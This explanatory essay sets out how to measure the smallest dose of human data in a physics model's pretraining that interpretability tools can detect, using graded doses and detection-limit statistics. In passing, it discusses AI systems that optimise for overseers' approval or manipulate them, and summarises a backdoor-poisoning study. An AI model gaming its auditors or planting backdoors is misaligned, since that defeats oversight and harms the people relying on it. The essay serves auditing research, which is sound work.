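# Detection thresholds for small amounts of human data in pretraining

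## Why anyone would look for traces of human data in a model

Large AI models get most of their abilities from pretraining, the long first stage of training in which a neural network learns to predict its data piece by piece. For text, the pieces are tokens, which are words or fragments of words. What a model can do afterwards depends heavily on the data, so developers who want a model to lack some kind of knowledge often start by leaving it out of the training set. For example, they could leave out all data about people and still have a model learn physics from simulations. Researchers can check whether this worked using interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a trained network, but it is an open question how little human data interpretability tools can reliably detect.

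Suppose a laboratory trains such a model on 100 billion tokens of simulation output: fluid flows, plasmas and sound waves in a room. After training ends, an engineer finds that the filter missed the simulation software's support forum, about 2 million tokens of users asking for help, complaining about the documentation and thanking each other. An auditor must then decide whether the finished model represents people. The stray text (the contamination) makes up only 0.002% of the tokens, but it is about as long as fifteen novels. Either number might be the one that matters, so it is useful to state the dose, the amount of human data in a training set, as both a share and a count.

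Walrus is a physics model of roughly this kind. It has 1.3 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and was trained on nineteen physical scenarios, ranging from astrophysics to classical fluids. *Physics Steering* (2025) and *Sparse probes and murky physics* (2026) both used interpretability methods developed on language models to look for physical concepts in Walrus.

The accident is realistic too. The closest real cases come from "vintage" language models, which developers train only on text from before some date. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a 13-billion-parameter model whose training text was meant to stop at the end of 1930. The developers used a classifier to catch documents with anachronistic phrases, but an earlier, smaller version could still name Franklin Roosevelt as the president of 1936 and list New Deal laws, and the larger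 one had picked up some details about the United Nations and the division of Germany. *A Language Model from 1913* (Luo, Shinnick and colleagues, 2026) traces two leaks in TypewriterLM, a model with a 1913 cutoff, to library metadata. A journal's catalogue date can be the year the series began, so a periodical founded before 1913 could bring in all its later volumes. Text about the founding of Czecho-Slovakia in 1918 and the Civil Rights Act of 1964 entered the training data this way.

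Forum posts in a corpus of physics simulations should be easier to spot than a page from 1935 among pages from 1929, because the posts look nothing like simulation output, while pages from those two years look much alike. But both probably get in the same way, when someone filters files by a label that is wrong for some of them.

### The case for keeping people out, and the reply

In 2019 Kumar and Garrabrant, both affiliated with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an AI safety nonprofit, published a post called *Thoughts on Human Models*. They argued for putting more effort into AI designs that don't use human models, meaning a system's learned models of what people approve of or of other aspects of how people think and behave.

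Kumar and Garrabrant's central argument is that an AI system that models humans is harder to audit. For example, engineers might test a system that designs transit networks by running it on invented city data and checking whether the plan looks sensible. If the system learned only about routes and travel times, it can produce a plan that looks good mainly by producing one that is good. If it also learned what engineers approve of, it can optimise for their approval directly, and its search will tend to end at a bad plan that looks good whenever such a plan is easier to find than a good one. The engineers will find this hard to notice, because the system has modelled the judgement they are using to check it. Kumar and Garrabrant describe the problem in terms of mutual information, a measure of how much one thing reveals about another. A human model raises the mutual information between the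 system's outputs and the audit, which makes the audit less independent. They compare this to a student preparing from past exam papers, after which the exam is no longer a fair measure of what the student knows about the subject.

Leaving human data out of training does not remove the problem entirely. If engineers reject a flawed plan, adjust the system and try again, their adjustments favour flawed plans that they fail to notice. Kumar and Garrabrant think this pressure is weaker than in a system that models humans, because the engineers apply it from outside and only occasionally, whereas such a system can apply it throughout its own search.

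They had other reasons for avoiding human models. An accurate model of human psychology is most of what a system would need to manipulate its overseers. A bug that flips the sign of a system's objective seems much worse when the objective refers to human preferences than when it refers to solving puzzles. A detailed enough model of a person might even have morally relevant experiences of its own. Garrabrant later gave the most weight to a different reason, the one closest to the auditor's job. It seems feasible to tell whether a system reasons about physics or about people, but it may not be feasible to tell whether it models people for good purposes or to manipulate them. A developer who wants a limit that an inspector can check would then apply it to all human models.

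One commenter on the post agreed with much of its reasoning but rejected its conclusion, arguing that AI systems will contain human models and that researchers should accept this and work out how to deal with them. The commenter reasoned that developers want only a very small set of the things a system could do, and each bit of information about what they want halves the remaining possibilities. The most useful systems will be those that take in the most such bits, and a system with that much information about human wishes can already model humans. Avoiding human models therefore limits how useful a system can be. It is worthwhile only if someone can accept that limit, and the commenter could think of only two situations where that would be possible, very strong global coordination or a single developer with an enormous lead.

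This seems right about general assistants. It applies less to a physics model, where the specification can be an equation and success can be a number that matches an experiment. The disagreement is about how much of the valuable work resembles the physics case, and nobody in the exchange claimed to know. Either way, a developer who chooses to avoid human models needs to know whether the attempt succeeded. Kumar and Garrabrant add that human modelling is worth doing very well or not at all. On that view, even small amounts of human data matter, because they could give a model a slight, accidental and badly learned picture of people, which would be worse than none.

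### What counts as human data

Other commenters doubted that anyone can keep human influence out. Humans choose the problems, design the hardware and decide which quantities to record, and they are bad at noticing their own assumptions. One commenter suggested that a developer who reduces the total amount of human modelling may be left with the part that is implicit and hardest to find. The sensible answer in the thread was that the aim is to avoid particular hazards. A definition of "human-independent" that allows only quantum field theory is too strict for that purpose.

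A workable definition has three parts. Human data is training data that people wrote, that records their behaviour, or that describes them. The parts come apart in ordinary cases:

| Data | People wrote it | Records behaviour | Describes people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat logs | yes | yes | yes |
| Turnstile counts, mouse clicks | no | yes | no |
| Physics textbook with names in it | yes | no | in passing |
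| Simulation code | yes | no | only in comments |
| Simulation output | no | no | no |

Chat logs are clearly human data. Turnstile counts contain no language, but a model that predicts them well has learned when people go to work. Deleting Galileo and the boy who throws a ball from a skateboard from a physics textbook would remove the descriptions of people, but the order of the chapters and the warnings about common errors would still reflect what human readers find difficult. Simulation code contains variable names, comments and the round numbers that people tend to choose. Even the simulation's output contains some information about people, because somebody chose which flows were worth simulating. Kumar and Garrabrant make the same point about puzzles, which contain information about whoever designed them.

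"Zero" therefore depends on which rows count as human data. Suppose the 100 billion tokens in the example also included 50 million tokens of textbooks and 1 billion tokens of simulation code, both added deliberately. If only the forum counts as human data, the dose is 0.002%. Counting the textbooks too raises it to 0.052%, and adding the code raises it to about 1.05%, some five hundred times the first figure. A claim that a tool can detect a dose of 0.01% means little unless we know what was counted.

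Data written by another AI system is a borderline case that the table leaves out. In experiments on what Cloud and colleagues named subliminal learning, a "teacher" model was instructed to have some trait, such as an obsession with cats, and then generated plain sequences of numbers. A "student" model trained on those numbers sometimes took on the trait, though the numbers never mentioned it. If number sequences can transmit a trait, descriptions of simulations written by a chatbot might carry traces of the human text the chatbot was trained on. However, the experiments used fine-tuning, which is further training of a finished model, so they are only weak evidence about pretraining from scratch. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) also attributes the effect, in its title, to LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains only a small number of added weights.

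### What the auditor has to work with

When a model processes a token, each layer computes a list of numbers, called an activation, and passes it on. An activation can have thousands of entries, and *Sparse probes and murky physics* points out that the axes of a space with that many dimensions have no obvious meaning.

Researchers look for features in a model's activations. A feature is a property of the input that the model represents, such as "this token is part of a French sentence" or "the fluid is rotating here". According to the linear representation hypothesis, each feature corresponds to a direction in activation space, and the further an activation extends in that direction, the more strongly the feature is present. One way to test this is to add a vector in that direction to the activations and see how the output changes. *Physics Steering* did this with Walrus, adding vectors for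 physical concepts in the middle of a simulation run.

A model with 4,000 numbers per activation could hold at most 4,000 features if every feature needed a direction at right angles to all the others. The superposition hypothesis is that networks get around this limit by using directions that are only nearly at right angles, of which there are vastly more. The features then interfere with one another slightly, which does little harm as long as few of them are present at once. Superposition would explain why a single neuron, one of the 4,000 numbers, often responds to several unrelated concepts. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes this pattern. Superposition would also make the auditor's work harder. Human text accounts for one token in 50,000 in the example, and a feature for people would have to fit into the room left by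 the physics features, overlapping with features for other things.

Four kinds of tool try to read activations in spite of this:

- A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that rewrites each activation as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary. The hope is that each entry, or latent, matches one feature.
- A crosscoder learns one such dictionary for two models at once, so that an auditor can look for latents that belong to only one of them. Finding what differs inside two models by comparing their internals is called model diffing.
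- A similarity index is a single number for how alike two models' activations are on the same inputs.
- A probe is a small classifier trained to read a chosen property from activations, for instance whether the input mentions a person.

Barez and colleagues warn that many of the features SAEs extract may be illusory or may play no causal part in what the model does, and that a probe alone establishes only a correlation. In a physics model, a latent for people will probably stay at zero while the model processes fluid flows, so the auditor has to feed in human text. The model has hardly ever processed such text, so odd activations may only reflect that the input is unfamiliar.

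### In the data, in the model, in use

Three questions are easily confused: whether human data was in the training set, whether the model represents what that data was about, and whether the model uses that representation. Each needs its own evidence, and answering one rarely settles the others.

The vintage models show how much the first two can differ. Luo and colleagues asked their model and several others about historical events. Under their strict standard, an answer counted only if it gave the right year and added something true beyond the wording of the question. The version of TypewriterLM with the most leakage passed for 0.1% of events after 1913, about one event in 1,168. This is weak evidence of a nearly clean corpus, because the same version passed for only 6.2% of events before 1913, which its corpus was supposed to cover. A model that fails to recall most of what it was meant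 to learn will also fail to recall most of what leaked in, and Luo and colleagues note that a model may have seen an event without being able to recall it. They add that leaked social values would be even harder to detect than leaked events, since somebody has to elicit the right responses and then judge them. Traces of human data in a physics model are likely to resemble the values more than the events, because there is no list of questions with correct answers for testing whether a model represents people.

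The inference can also fail in the other direction. A model trained on a corpus with no chat logs might still learn something about its makers from code comments or from text that a chatbot wrote.

A model can also represent a feature without using it. A probe might detect from the physics model's activations, with high accuracy, that a person wrote a text, even though nothing downstream depends on that information. To test whether the model uses it, the auditor has to remove the probe's direction from the activations and see which predictions change. If only the predictions on forum posts get worse, the model uses the feature for forum posts, and its predictions about fluid dynamics are as independent of people as before. The audit argument is mostly about use, since an output can exploit human judgement only if a model of humans has shaped it. An unused representation is still worth knowing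 about, because later training might draw on it.

Observing outputs alone will not close these gaps. Barez and colleagues note that behavioural tests can confirm that a capability is present but not that it is absent, which is one of their reasons for examining a model's internals. Examining internals has a similar problem. When an SAE or a probe finds nothing about people, the dose of human data may have been below the learning threshold, the smallest dose at which the model forms a representation. Or the model may have formed a representation, but from a dose below the detection threshold, the smallest dose that this particular tool detects at stated rates of false alarms and misses. An auditor cannot distinguish these cases from that model alone and needs other models, trained in the same way on doses measured beforehand.

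## How to design an experiment with graded doses

Reference models with known doses let the auditor use a method from chemistry. To find out how little lead an instrument can detect in water, chemists prepare samples with known amounts of lead, including some with none, and look for the smallest amount whose readings are clearly distinguishable from those of the lead-free samples. In this experiment each sample is a whole pretrained model, which is expensive, so many of the design choices are about how to allocate the samples.

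### Training the reference models

A model with 1 billion parameters is small enough to train many times. It needs 20 billion tokens by a common rule of about 20 tokens per parameter, and every reference model gets exactly that number. The physics data should come from simulations that the experimenters run themselves, because a corpus from elsewhere may already contain stray human data. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) faced this problem in *Hubble*, where they trained pairs of language models, one on web text and the other on the same text with known insertions. Before inserting anything, they searched the web text for matches to the planned insertions and removed 7,540 documents.

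The doses start at zero, then rise tenfold at each step from one token in 10 million (10⁻⁷, or 2,000 tokens) to 1%. The threshold could lie anywhere in that range, and equally spaced doses would waste most of the models on the top of it. In *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) did use equal spacing. They pretrained language models on clean web text plus posts from the forum 4chan, which made up 0%, 5%, 10% and so on up to 25% of the data. That spacing suited their question, which was whether toxic training data makes a model easier to detoxify afterwards, but it is too coarse for the physics auditor, whose stray support forum was 0.002% of the corpus, 2,500 times less than their smallest nonzero dose. After a first pass with tenfold steps, the experimenters can add doses where the scores begin to rise, perhaps doubling each time.

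Human data should replace an equal number of physics tokens, so that the number of training steps is the same at every dose. At doses below 1%, this removes little of the physics data. Li and colleagues instead added the toxic posts to a constant amount of clean text, so that no effect could come from a loss of clean text, but their most heavily dosed models therefore trained on 28% more tokens than the zero-dose ones. Wei and colleagues used replacement. They spliced each inserted text into an existing training sequence, between two documents, and trimmed the sequence back to its original length, so the rest of the training data stayed nearly the same and in the same order.

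Each dose also needs several random seeds. The seed sets the model's initial weights and the order of its data, so two models trained on identical data with different seeds end up with different weights. If the experimenters use every seed at every dose, each dosed model has a zero-dose twin. Shihab, Akter and Sharma (2026), in *When Is Benchmark Contamination Detectable?*, show why twins are useful. They continued training a small language model on items from a question-answering benchmark and tested whether a detector could distinguish those items from others left out of the training. When the training data contained only the answers, the detector found a small gap of about 0.19 standard deviations between the two groups. The zero-dose twins showed the same gap, so exposure to the answers had no measurable effect.

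The experimenters then repeat the series at two or three model sizes, since the threshold may change with size. They should mix the human data into the reference models' pretraining, as would have happened with the suspect model. Fine-tuning human data into one finished physics model would take much less compute, but *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026), which examines models trained to have known quirks, reports that how readable a quirk is depends strongly on how it was trained in.

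### Four ways to count a dose

A share of 1.5×10⁻⁵ in a corpus of 20 billion tokens is 300,000 tokens. If forum posts average 1,680 tokens, that could be about 180 different posts, 18 posts repeated ten times each, or one post repeated 180 times. Share, token count, number of distinct documents and number of repetitions can all vary separately, and there is evidence that each can matter.

Wei and colleagues found that how well a model memorises a text depends on the text's share of the corpus. They inserted the same set of texts into corpora of 100 billion and 500 billion tokens, with each text appearing between 0 and 256 times. For the same number of copies, the models trained on the larger corpus memorised the texts less well on nearly all tasks, because the insertions were diluted by more of the other data.

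Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found the opposite for backdoors, hidden behaviours that a trigger phrase sets off. They inserted documents in which a trigger preceded gibberish and pretrained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters. At every size, 250 documents (420,000 tokens) were enough to create the backdoor, though they made up 0.0035% of the smallest model's data and 0.00016% of the largest one's. Training the two smaller sizes on half or double the usual amount of clean data also made little difference, which suggests that the result doesn't depend on larger models offsetting the dilution by learning from fewer examples.

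The two results may differ because a memorised passage resembles much of the other text in the corpus, so further training can overwrite it, whereas nothing else in the corpus contains the trigger. Forum posts among fluid simulations look more like the trigger case, which would make the number of human tokens matter more than their share of the corpus, but this is a guess. An experiment could test it with three groups of models of the same size. One group would train on 300,000 human tokens in 20 billion, another on 300,000 in 100 billion, and the last on 1.5 million in 100 billion. The two groups with 300,000 human tokens will score alike if the number determines the score, whereas the first and last groups will score alike if the share does.

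Models learn different things from repeated text than from varied text. Wei and colleagues also trained models on many paraphrases of invented biographies instead of exact copies. At high numbers of repetitions, their 8-billion-parameter model trained on paraphrases was better than the one trained on exact copies at supplying a personal detail when given only the person's name. A model's representation of people in general probably depends more on the number of different posts than on repeats of one post. The main series should therefore use distinct documents once each, with a few extra models trained at one dose to measure the effect of repetition.

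Measuring the dose as a share of tokens has another weakness in a physics corpus. The number of tokens in a snapshot of a flow depends on the resolution and on how the developers split it into tokens. If they double the tokens per snapshot, the share of human data roughly halves, though the model still trains on the same posts. An absolute count of human tokens at least stays the same.

### From scores to a threshold

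In 1968 the chemist Lloyd Currie applied eight published definitions of "detection limit" to the same radioactivity measurement. The results differed by a factor of nearly 1,000, according to *Limits for Qualitative Detection and Quantitative Determination*, from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Currie replaced these definitions with limits based on the accepted risks of a false alarm and a miss. The critical level is the reading above which an analyst reports a detection, and it depends on the accepted risk of a false alarm. The detection limit is the true amount that will usually produce a reading above that level, and it depends on both risks.

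Clinical laboratories use nearly the same scheme, in which the critical level has the name "limit of blank". Armbruster and Pry (2008), in *Limit of Blank, Limit of Detection and Limit of Quantitation*, give the formulas, where SD is the standard deviation:

limit of blank = mean of blanks + 1.645 × SD of blanks

limit of detection = limit of blank + 1.645 × SD at a low dose

In a normal distribution, 95% of values lie below the mean plus 1.645 SDs, so the formulas allow a 5% false-alarm rate and a 5% miss rate. An older method measured only blanks and set the limit two or three SDs above their mean. Armbruster and Pry quote a criticism that this method "defines only the ability to measure nothing". The method gives no evidence that a low dose would produce a higher reading.

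The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose an interpretability tool gives each model one score, and the zero-dose models average 2.0 with an SD of 0.5. (The average is above zero because even a model that never trained on human text responds to it in some way.) The limit of blank is then 2.0 + 1.645 × 0.5, or about 2.82. The auditor calls a model contaminated if it scores above this limit, as about 5% of clean models will. If low-dose models have an SD of 0.6, the limit of detection is 2.82 + 1.645 × 0.6, or about 3.81.

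This limit is still a score, and the auditor wants a dose. To convert it, the experimenters fit a response curve to the average scores at each dose. Suppose the curve is

score = 2 + 1.5 × log₁₀(1 + dose/10⁻⁶),

with the dose as a share of tokens. It is nearly flat for doses far below one in a million, and well above that point each tenfold increase adds about 1.5. A score of 3.81 requires the logarithm to be about 1.21, so 1 + dose/10⁻⁶ is about 16 and the dose is about 1.5×10⁻⁵. That is 300,000 tokens in 20 billion, or a little over two novels.

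| Dose (share) | Human tokens in 20 billion | Average score | Models above 2.82 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 2.00 | 5% |
| 10⁻⁶ | 20,000 | 2.45 | 27% |
| 10⁻⁵ | 200,000 | 3.56 | 89% |
| 1.5×10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 3.81 | 95% |
| 10⁻⁴ | 2 million | 5.01 | over 99.9% |

The stray support forum made up 2 million of 100 billion tokens, a share of 2×10⁻⁵, which is above this threshold both as a share and as a count. In a corpus of 1 trillion tokens, the same forum would be far below the threshold as a share but nearly seven times above it as a count. An auditor could not tell whether the tool should have detected it without knowing whether detection depends on the share or the count.

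The cut at 2.82 is one choice among many. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate for every possible cut. The area under it (AUC) is the chance that a randomly chosen dosed model scores higher than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect separation. *Correcting test set contamination by spiking the training data* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports AUCs at known doses, but for ranking individual test questions within one model rather than ranking models. For questions from a general-knowledge benchmark, one detector had an AUC of 0.56 when the training data contained a single copy, 0.79 with 16 copies and 1.00 with 64 or more.

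Some researchers define the threshold by the AUC. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, made small changes of graded size to language models and counted an AUC of 0.9 as good detection. In the invented example, the AUC reaches 0.9 at about 73,000 tokens, a quarter of the threshold above. At that dose, the auditor's cut would miss nearly 40% of contaminated models. Researchers therefore need to report error rates with any threshold they publish, or readers will repeat the confusion that Currie found.

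The formulas also assume that scores at a given dose form a bell curve. Near the learning threshold, they might instead form two clusters, because some seeds might form a representation of people and others none. In the backdoor experiments, 100 documents did not work and 250 did, so the transition can be fairly sharp. CLSI's *Evaluation of Detection Capability for Clinical Laboratory Measurement Procedures* (2012), the standard that medical laboratories follow, includes a probit method for estimating the detection limit. The analyst records the fraction of samples that the test flags at each dose, fits an S-shaped curve to those fractions, and finds the dose at which the curve reaches 95%. This method works even if the scores form two clusters, but it requires many models at several doses.

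### What more seeds buy

If a tool raises no false alarms in ten zero-dose models, that result rules out only false-alarm rates above about 26%, with 95% confidence. If the true rate is p, the chance of no false alarms in ten models is (1 − p)¹⁰, which stays above 5% until p reaches about 26%.

| Zero-dose models, no false alarms | Highest false-alarm rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 2 | 78% |
| 3 | 63% |
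| 5 | 45% |
| 10 | 26% |
| 20 | 14% |
| 59 | just under 5% |

The same arithmetic applies to misses in dosed models. Armbruster and Pry recommend 60 blanks and 60 low-dose samples for a manufacturer establishing these limits, and 20 of each for a laboratory checking them. In pretraining research, even ten seeds is unusual. *PolyPythias* (2025) extended an existing family of language models to ten seeds at each of five sizes, and found training mostly stable.

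The formula for the limit of blank needs fewer models than simple counting does because it infers the tail from an assumed bell curve, but ten models give only a rough estimate of the SD. If ten blanks have an SD of 0.5, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from 0.34 to 0.91. In the invented example, this uncertainty alone could put the threshold anywhere from about 200,000 to 900,000 tokens. If the experimenters don't trust the bell curve, they can rank the blank scores instead. With 60 blanks, the standard rule puts the limit halfway between the 57th and 58th scores, as *Development of an assay of plasma neurofilament light chain utilizing immunomagnetic reduction* did for a blood test. With ten blanks, the same rule picks the highest score.

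Having only one zero-dose model also raises the detection limit. Some tools, such as crosscoders, compare the suspect model directly with another model, so the difference contains the random variation of both. Currie's detection limit is 3.29 SDs above the blank when the blank's average is well known and 4.65 SDs when each measurement comes with a single blank. On the invented response curve, with an SD of 0.5 at every dose, those limits correspond to about 230,000 and 690,000 tokens. The auditor would avoid most of that increase by comparing the suspect with many zero-dose models and averaging the results.

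Only separately trained models count as samples here. Running the tool a thousand times on one model measures the noise in the readings, but not how much models vary from seed to seed. Shihab and colleagues apply the same principle to test questions, treating all repeated readings of one question as a single observation.

They also used a normal approximation to choose how many test questions an audit would need for an 80% chance of detection, but the actual chance was lower, between 1% and 74%, in all nine combinations of model and text that passed their checks. Simulating the actual test gave much better plans. For the dose experiment, the safest check is to train about 20 new models at the estimated threshold and count how many fall below the limit of blank. If more than one does, the estimated threshold is too low.

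### Correcting for thousands of latents

So far the tool has given each model one score. An SAE or crosscoder gives thousands, one for each latent. If the dictionary has 16,000 latents and each has a 5% chance of a false alarm, about 800 will look human-specific in a model that never trained on human data.

The Bonferroni correction divides the accepted error rate by the number of tests. Here each latent would need a false-alarm rate of 0.05/16,000, about three in a million, which puts the limit of blank about 4.5 SDs above the mean instead of 1.645. If every latent behaved like the score in the invented example, the detection threshold would rise from 300,000 tokens to about 2.9 million. Holm's method is slightly less strict. It compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/16,000, the next with 0.05/15,999 and so on, stopping at the first p-value that exceeds its cutoff.

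With few seeds, even a consistent result may not remain significant after correction for multiple tests. In Shihab and colleagues' experiment, three comparisons between types of contamination came out the same way in all five seeds. The chance of such agreement from coin flips is 1 in 32, or about 3%, for each comparison. Holm's correction for three tests raised this to 9%, so even perfect agreement was not significant at the usual 5% level. Testing thousands of latents this way would require more than five seeds.

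A better option is to reduce each model to one score before comparing models, such as the largest difference that any latent shows between human and physics text. The zero-dose models go through the same search, so their scores already reflect how large a difference chance can produce among 16,000 latents. This comparison tests whether a model is contaminated, but it doesn't show which latents provide the evidence. Analysts can examine individual latents afterwards and confirm what they find in models they have not used yet.

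The analysts should not know the doses while they do this. They have to judge whether a latent that activates on greetings and apologies represents people or only short sentences, and they may be too ready to choose people if they know the model had a 1% dose. A colleague can give the models random names and mix in an undisclosed number of zero-dose ones. The analysts can use a few pilot models to choose the layer, dictionary size, test texts and scoring rule, but they must then freeze those choices and measure the threshold on other models. Shihab and colleagues also set limits before seeing their results, and when one measure came out at 2.23 against a tolerance of 2, they withdrew the scaling claim that depended on it.

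### What else might produce a difference

The tool may respond to the format of the human data rather than its content. In a corpus of simulation output, forum posts might be the only English text, so a latent that appears only in dosed models could represent English, or simply text. Shihab and colleagues found a similar problem when they compared texts a model had trained on with texts from a different collection. A classifier given only the texts, without access to the model, separated the two groups with an AUC of 0.95. When they split a single collection at random, the AUC fell to between 0.48 and 0.54, close to chance. In *The Reliability Gap in Benchmark Auditing*, Zarzecki, Dubiński and Cygert (2026) found that one leading detection method produced false positives when its reference texts differed in style or content from the suspect texts. The three methods they tested were correct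 in only 201 of 335 cases.

Random splitting does not remove the differences between forum posts and fluid-flow data, so the dose experiment needs another control. Some models should receive a matching dose of unusual data that has nothing to do with people, such as star catalogues or automatic error messages from the simulation software. If a tool flags these models as often as the ones dosed with forum posts, it detects foreign data in general. That may still be enough for an auditor who only wants to know whether the filter failed. A claim that the model represents people requires the tool to flag the models dosed with forum posts more often, which will probably take a higher dose.

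The timing of the human data during training also matters. Wei and colleagues trained versions of their 1-billion-parameter model with the inserted texts confined to one quarter of pretraining. The model given the texts in the first quarter had not memorised them by the end of training, while the model given them in the last quarter had memorised more than one given them throughout. The main series should scatter human data at random through training, with a few extra models that get it early or late. The extra models are needed because a real accident in which the forum arrived in the first week of training could leave fewer traces than the threshold from the main series suggests.

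Human text is unfamiliar even to the zero-dose models, so they will also respond to it oddly. *The Model Organism Lottery* left SAEs out of its main results for a related reason. On prompts unrelated to the planted quirk, their noise floor was so high that little usable signal remained. All the reference models should process the same test texts, including unfamiliar material that isn't about people. None of the test posts may come from the training dose, because a model that responds to a post it trained on may have memorised that post without learning anything general about people. Holding out whole discussion threads is safest.

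### Whether anyone has run it

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have run this whole experiment, for human data or any other kind, though several have run parts of it.

| Study | Doses | Seeds per setting | Model sizes | Internals examined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | 0% to 25% toxic text, six levels | 2 | 1 | probes, at 0% and 25% only |
| Wei and colleagues (Hubble) | 0 to 256 copies, mixed within each model | 1 | 2 in the main runs | no |
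| Souly and colleagues | 100, 250 or 500 documents | 3 | 4 | no |
| *PolyPythias* | none | 10 | 5 | yes |

Li and colleagues come closest to this design. They pretrained separate models on graded doses of toxic text, then probed them, and found that probes for toxicity were more accurate on average in the model with 25% toxic text than in the one with none. But they compared only two models, so the result does not show how much probe accuracy varies from seed to seed, and without probe results for the four doses in between, there is no response curve. All their models had also trained on billions of tokens of human text. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) supplies another part of the design, using crosscoders to compare checkpoints from different points in pretraining, but it does not use graded doses.

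The computation required does not fully explain the gap. Each of Li and colleagues' runs took under 12 hours on 16 H100 processors, or less than 192 processor-hours. An experiment with sixty zero-dose models, sixty near the threshold and ten at each of six other doses would take 180 runs of that size, or about 35,000 processor-hours. Training a single 13-billion-parameter model on 260 billion tokens would take roughly as much computation as all 180 runs, so anyone who wants a threshold for large models will have to extrapolate from small ones.

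## Theory of how limited capacity treats rare features

Extrapolating a detection threshold from small models requires an explanation of why the threshold should change with model size. The usual explanation starts from limited capacity. A network that cannot represent everything in its data reduces its average error most by representing common features and leaving out the rarest. The same argument applies to any dictionary that an auditor trains on the model's activations, because a dictionary has a limited number of latents. Human data must therefore be common enough to pass two cutoffs, one in the model and one in the dictionary.

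### What a model leaves out

Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, studied the first cutoff in networks small enough to understand completely. The input is a list x of n features, each of which is zero most of the time. The network compresses the list into m numbers, with m smaller than n, and then reconstructs it:

h = Wx, x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

Column i of W is the direction that represents feature i, b is a list of offsets, and ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Without the ReLU, the loss that training minimises has roughly this form, where Iᵢ is the importance of feature i:

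loss ≈ Σ Iᵢ(1 − |Wᵢ|²)² + Σ Iⱼ(Wᵢ·Wⱼ)²

The first sum shrinks when the network gives a feature a direction of full length. The second, called interference, grows when two directions overlap, because one feature then registers as a small amount of the other. A purely linear network never benefits from representing more than m features, so it keeps the m most important and drops the rest.

The ReLU changes this when features are rare. Suppose two features share one dimension by pointing in opposite directions. When only one appears, the ReLU sets the other's negative reading to zero, and the reconstruction is perfect. They cancel only when both appear. If each independently has the value 1 in 5% of inputs, they appear together in 0.25% of inputs. Sharing then gives an average squared error of 0.005, against about 0.05 for dropping one of the features. Elhage and colleagues' network, which had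 two dimensions for five features, kept two features when all were always present, four when each was absent 80% of the time, and all five when each was absent 90% of the time.

The transitions are abrupt. In one experiment, five equally important features, each present in 5% of inputs, took up the corners of a pentagon. The researchers then made one feature rarer. The pentagon stretched at first, but once that feature was about 2.5 times rarer than the others, the best solution was to drop it and arrange the other four in opposite pairs. Neighbouring corners of a pentagon overlap, so the common features cause false readings on the rare one. The error from those readings depends on how frequent the common features are, while the benefit of storing the rare feature depends on its own frequency.

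A factor of 2.5 is probably less discouraging than it looks for human data that makes up one token in 50,000. Two dimensions leave almost no room for features, and features for people have an advantage over independent features. They will almost never coincide with features for vortices, because a forum post and a snapshot of a flow rarely share a context. When Elhage and colleagues trained networks on features that never coincide, the networks tended to give them opposite directions, where the ReLU removes the interference. A feature for people could probably share a dimension with a physical feature with little interference.

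Large networks also probably don't drop rare features completely. Liu, Liu and Gore (2025), in *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, adapted the same toy model and controlled the amount of superposition through weight decay, a training term that shrinks weights. With enough decay, the network represented roughly as many features as it had dimensions, starting with the most frequent, and ignored the rest. When they reversed the term so that it pushed every direction towards full length, nearly all features got a direction, but the rarer ones had shorter directions that overlapped more. In m dimensions, about m²/2 features could have directions with only small overlaps, or 8 million for activations of 4,000 numbers. *On the Limits of Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) summarises a similar earlier result, in which the best use of capacity gives the less important features shared representations.

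Liu and colleagues then examined the output layers of four families of language models, from about 100 million to 70 billion parameters, counting each vocabulary token as a feature. The average squared overlap fell roughly as 1/m, as it does in toy models that represent every feature. If the inner layers behave the same way, rare features are represented faintly instead of being left out, and larger models represent them more clearly. The learning threshold would then depend on how clear a representation must be to count as learned. However, tokens are an easy test, because a language model needs an output direction for every token in its vocabulary but doesn't need a direction for a feature like "this user is annoyed".

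### A cutoff that falls with size

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, turned the capacity argument into a formula. They assume that what a model learns comes in indivisible pieces called quanta, such as a fact or the skill of continuing a numbered list. Ranked by how often they help with a prediction, the quanta have frequencies that follow a power law, with α above zero:

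p_k ∝ k^−(1+α)

If every quantum takes up C parameters, a model with P parameters has room for the P/C most frequent ones. The rarest of these has a frequency proportional to (P/C)^−(1+α), so this cutoff falls as the model grows. The amount of training data sets a second cutoff. If learning a quantum takes τ examples and the training set has D examples, the quantum must have a frequency of at least τ/D. The model learns a quantum only if its frequency reaches both cutoffs.

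The tighter limit determines whether the share or the count of human tokens matters. When capacity is the tighter limit, whether a model learns a quantum depends on the quantum's frequency, which is a share. When data are the tighter limit, the condition is D × p ≥ τ. Here D × p is a count, so the amount of physics data surrounding the human data makes no difference.

The theory also predicts that capacity stops being the limit above some model size if developers increase data in proportion to parameters. Across the six smallest Pythia models, loss fell with size at a rate that implies an α of about 0.083. At that α, ten times the parameters would lower the capacity cutoff by a factor of about 12, while ten times the data lowers the data cutoff by a factor of exactly ten. Once data is the limit, the threshold should be a fixed number of examples. The backdoors that took about 250 documents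 at every model size fit this prediction, though a backdoor is much simpler to learn than anything about people.

Michaud and colleagues tested the theory on an artificial task designed to meet its assumptions. The task had 500 subtasks, whose frequencies followed a power law. In each, a network had to determine whether the number of ones among three particular bits of a 100-bit string was odd or even. The networks learned the subtasks roughly in order of frequency, and each subtask required a fairly definite minimum amount of data. The order was noisier when the researchers varied network size, possibly because the random initial weights influenced which subtasks a network learned. Such an influence could split the scores near the learning threshold into two clusters in the dose experiment.

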